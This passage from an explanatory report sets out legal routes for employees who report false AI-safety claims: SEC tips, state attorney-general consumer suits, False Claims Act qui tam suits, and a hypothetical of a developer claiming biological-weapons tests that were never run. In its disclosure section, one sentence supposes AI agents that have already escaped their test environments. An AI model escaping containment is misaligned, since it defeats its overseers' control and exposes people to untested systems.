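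Awards depend on the SEC bringing cases, and it is bringing far fewer. New cases, excluding follow-on proceedings and cases over late filings, fell from 501 in fiscal year 2023 to 235 in 2026, while tips rose from 18,000 to about 26,000, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. That is a rise from about 36 tips per new case to about 111. The ratio exaggerates the competition, because two people sent about 12,000 of the tips in 2025 and may have continued in 2026. However, less than 7% of the new cases in 2026, or at most 16, were against listed companies or their subsidiaries, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

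The SEC says it is focusing on serious violations, including fraud and disclosure failures, and a fabricated safety test at a leading AI company would probably qualify. The totals should not discourage an employee with strong documents, but she would be unwise to count on the money when deciding whether to risk her job.

### State attorneys general

Every state has a consumer protection law, and most let the attorney general seek penalties for deceptive claims. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits all allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT's safety but made design choices that endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging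 ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida had sued in June and that similar consumer protection claims won $942 million from Meta.

The states have not yet proved their claims, and OpenAI says it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. The suits are mostly about chatbots and children, but the states also cite cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas wants to restrict OpenAI's testing of advanced AI and its development of self-improving models until the company has more safeguards. A court may well doubt that restricting tests inside a California laboratory is a suitable remedy for misleading Arkansas consumers. If Arkansas wins these restrictions, though, a judge will have more control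 over internal AI development under consumer law than any federal agency has.

A smaller case in Texas is closer to what a safety evaluator might report. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Under a settlement in September 2024, the company paid nothing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to tell hospitals about the product's risks. Someone who had worked on the company's tests could have quickly told the state whether the figure was accurate.

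State consumer laws generally provide no awards for whistleblowers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) notes that general anti-retaliation laws in various states may protect employees who report deceptive practices. An employee could take her evidence to a state that has already sued her company, since the state's lawyers will be looking for proof of what the company knew.

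The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 protects employees who report violations of consumer finance law to their employer, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau or another government authority. It covers lenders, other financial companies and many of the firms that serve them. The act might therefore cover an AI developer that supplies a bank's lending model, but probably not one that sells only a general chatbot. An employee has 180 days after retaliation to complain to the Labor Department. The bureau offers no awards to whistleblowers. The Trump administration has tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff, so a state may be more likely to investigate.

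### When the government is the customer

A company that lies to sell a model to a federal agency may violate the False Claims Act. The act covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or uses a false statement to get one paid. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A company found liable pays three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim.

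An employee can bring the case herself in a qui tam suit. She receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the Justice Department takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if she has to continue alone. Suppose an agency paid $20 million for a model it would not have bought if it had known the truth. Damages can be tripled, so they could reach $60 million, and her share would be $9 million to $15 million if the department took over. But in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year. Triple damages on a $1 purchase would give an employee little incentive to sue, although the penalties for each false claim would still apply.

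The False Claims Act forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and agents who try to stop a violation, including by complaining internally. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. The act applies to private and listed companies. It also covers any request for federal money, so it should cover the Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements, which may fall outside the main statute protecting defence contractors' staff.

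She files the suit under seal, so it stays secret and the company does not receive a copy. She also gives the Justice Department her evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and courts often extend it for years while the department investigates. She must not reveal that the suit exists, but she can generally report the same facts to other agencies.

Under the first-to-file rule, once someone has sued, only the government can bring a related suit based on the same facts. The rule stops latecomers from claiming a share for repeating what the government already knows. It also bars a suit by an employee who spends two months trying to persuade her managers if a colleague sues in the meantime. Because the colleague's suit is under seal, she may not learn about it until after she has filed her own.

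Secrecy helps investigators but seriously weakens an early warning system. James Glenn, who worked for a Danish distributor, told Cisco in 2008 that hackers could take control of its video surveillance software. He lost his job the next year and filed a qui tam suit in 2011. Cisco, which had sold the software to federal and state agencies, settled for $8.6 million in 2019, and Glenn received more than $1 million. The public learned of the suit eight years after he filed it. An AI company would probably replace a model several times in that period.

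The future of these suits is also somewhat uncertain. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that letting private people sue on the government's behalf violates the Constitution, although most courts have rejected that argument.

### A safety test that nobody ran

Suppose a private developer in San Francisco announces that its new model "passed all our biological weapons tests". The claim appears on its website, in a presentation to investors who then buy $2 billion of the company's shares, and in a bid that wins a $20 million federal contract. An evaluator knows that her team cancelled the tests to meet the release date.

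| Where the case goes | What the government or the employee must prove | How the case could fail |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material to them | Ordinary users may not choose a chatbot by its weapons tests |
| SEC | The claim was false, important to investors and connected with the sale of shares; the company knew this, was reckless or, for some offences, was careless | Investors may have known the truth or had no reason to care |
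| California's attorney general | The claim was likely to deceive the public, or was materially false about catastrophic risk under SB 53 | The company may have made the statement reasonably and in good faith, which is an exception under SB 53 |
| Court hearing a False Claims Act suit | The company knowingly made a false statement that mattered to the government's decision to pay | The agency may have kept paying after it learned the truth |

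All four cases depend on showing that the tests never happened. The evaluator knows that her own team didn't run them, but another team or an outside contractor might have. The cancelled job in the company's scheduler would be good evidence, as would an empty results folder or a manager's message telling the team to skip the tests. An investigator could settle much of the question by asking the company for the results. If the company cannot produce any, it will struggle to justify the sentence on its website.

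The FTC case is simple to prove, but materiality is its weak point. The FTC generally presumes that an express claim is material, but the company could argue that people use its chatbot to write emails and never think about biological weapons. The FTC would have an easier case if the company had falsely claimed to have tested how the chatbot treats children. If the FTC won, it would probably get an order against further false claims, and the company would face large fines only if it broke that order.

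The SEC case is more promising because money is involved. SEC lawyers would not have to prove that any investor lost money or relied on the sentence, but they would have to show that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. The company's decision to put it in the presentation would help them show that. The evaluator may not know what the company told investors, so a colleague in finance could be just as valuable a witness.

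The California attorney general's legal authority fits these reports most closely, because SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk whether or not anyone bought anything. The state's consumer laws allow penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each customer as a separate violation, the total could far exceed SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, though judges have wide discretion over the amount.

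In the False Claims Act suit, the evaluator would have to describe the fraud in detail from the start, including who made the statement, when, and how it led to a payment. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a false statement must really have mattered to the government's decision to pay. She has a strong case if the contract required the tests, but she may have none if the agency wanted the model to summarise meeting notes and would have bought it without the tests.

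A lawyer would probably advise her to prepare the qui tam suit first, because a colleague could file before her, and to send the SEC a tip at about the same time. She could also contact the attorney general, who might act sooner. None of the four cases would necessarily take the model off the market. The company could delete the sentence from its website, correct what it told investors and the agency, and keep selling the untested model.

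### Companies that promise little

A developer can avoid much of this risk by saying less. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that leaving out an important fact violates the main rule against misleading investors only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. The FTC took a similar view of consumer deception in a 1984 case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray burning fuel at their drivers. It found that the company's silence was not deceptive but that its failure to warn farmers was unfair. The FTC could use its unfairness power to bring a similar case over an AI model, but the Rytr reversal suggests that its current leaders are wary of such theories.

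Fraud law can even discourage companies from making useful promises, because investigators can check exact test results but have almost nothing to check in a claim that a company "evaluates models responsibly." The safety frameworks required by SB 53 solve only part of this problem, because developers decide much of what goes into them.

Disclosing a risk is also a good defence, unless the company describes a problem as possible when it has already happened, which can mislead investors. In 2021 the education company Pearson paid the SEC $1 million after describing a data breach as a hypothetical risk when it knew one had occurred. An AI developer might mislead investors in the same way if it warned that its agents "could" escape their test environments when some already had. An employee who knew that the escapes came before the warning could report it.

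But suppose the developer discloses on its website, in its investor presentation and in its federal bid that it has not tested the model for help with biological weapons and that the model may be dangerous. The evaluator may be right that releasing it is reckless, but she probably has no fraud to report to the FTC, the SEC or a state attorney general, and no basis for a False Claims Act suit, because customers, investors and the agency were all accurately warned.
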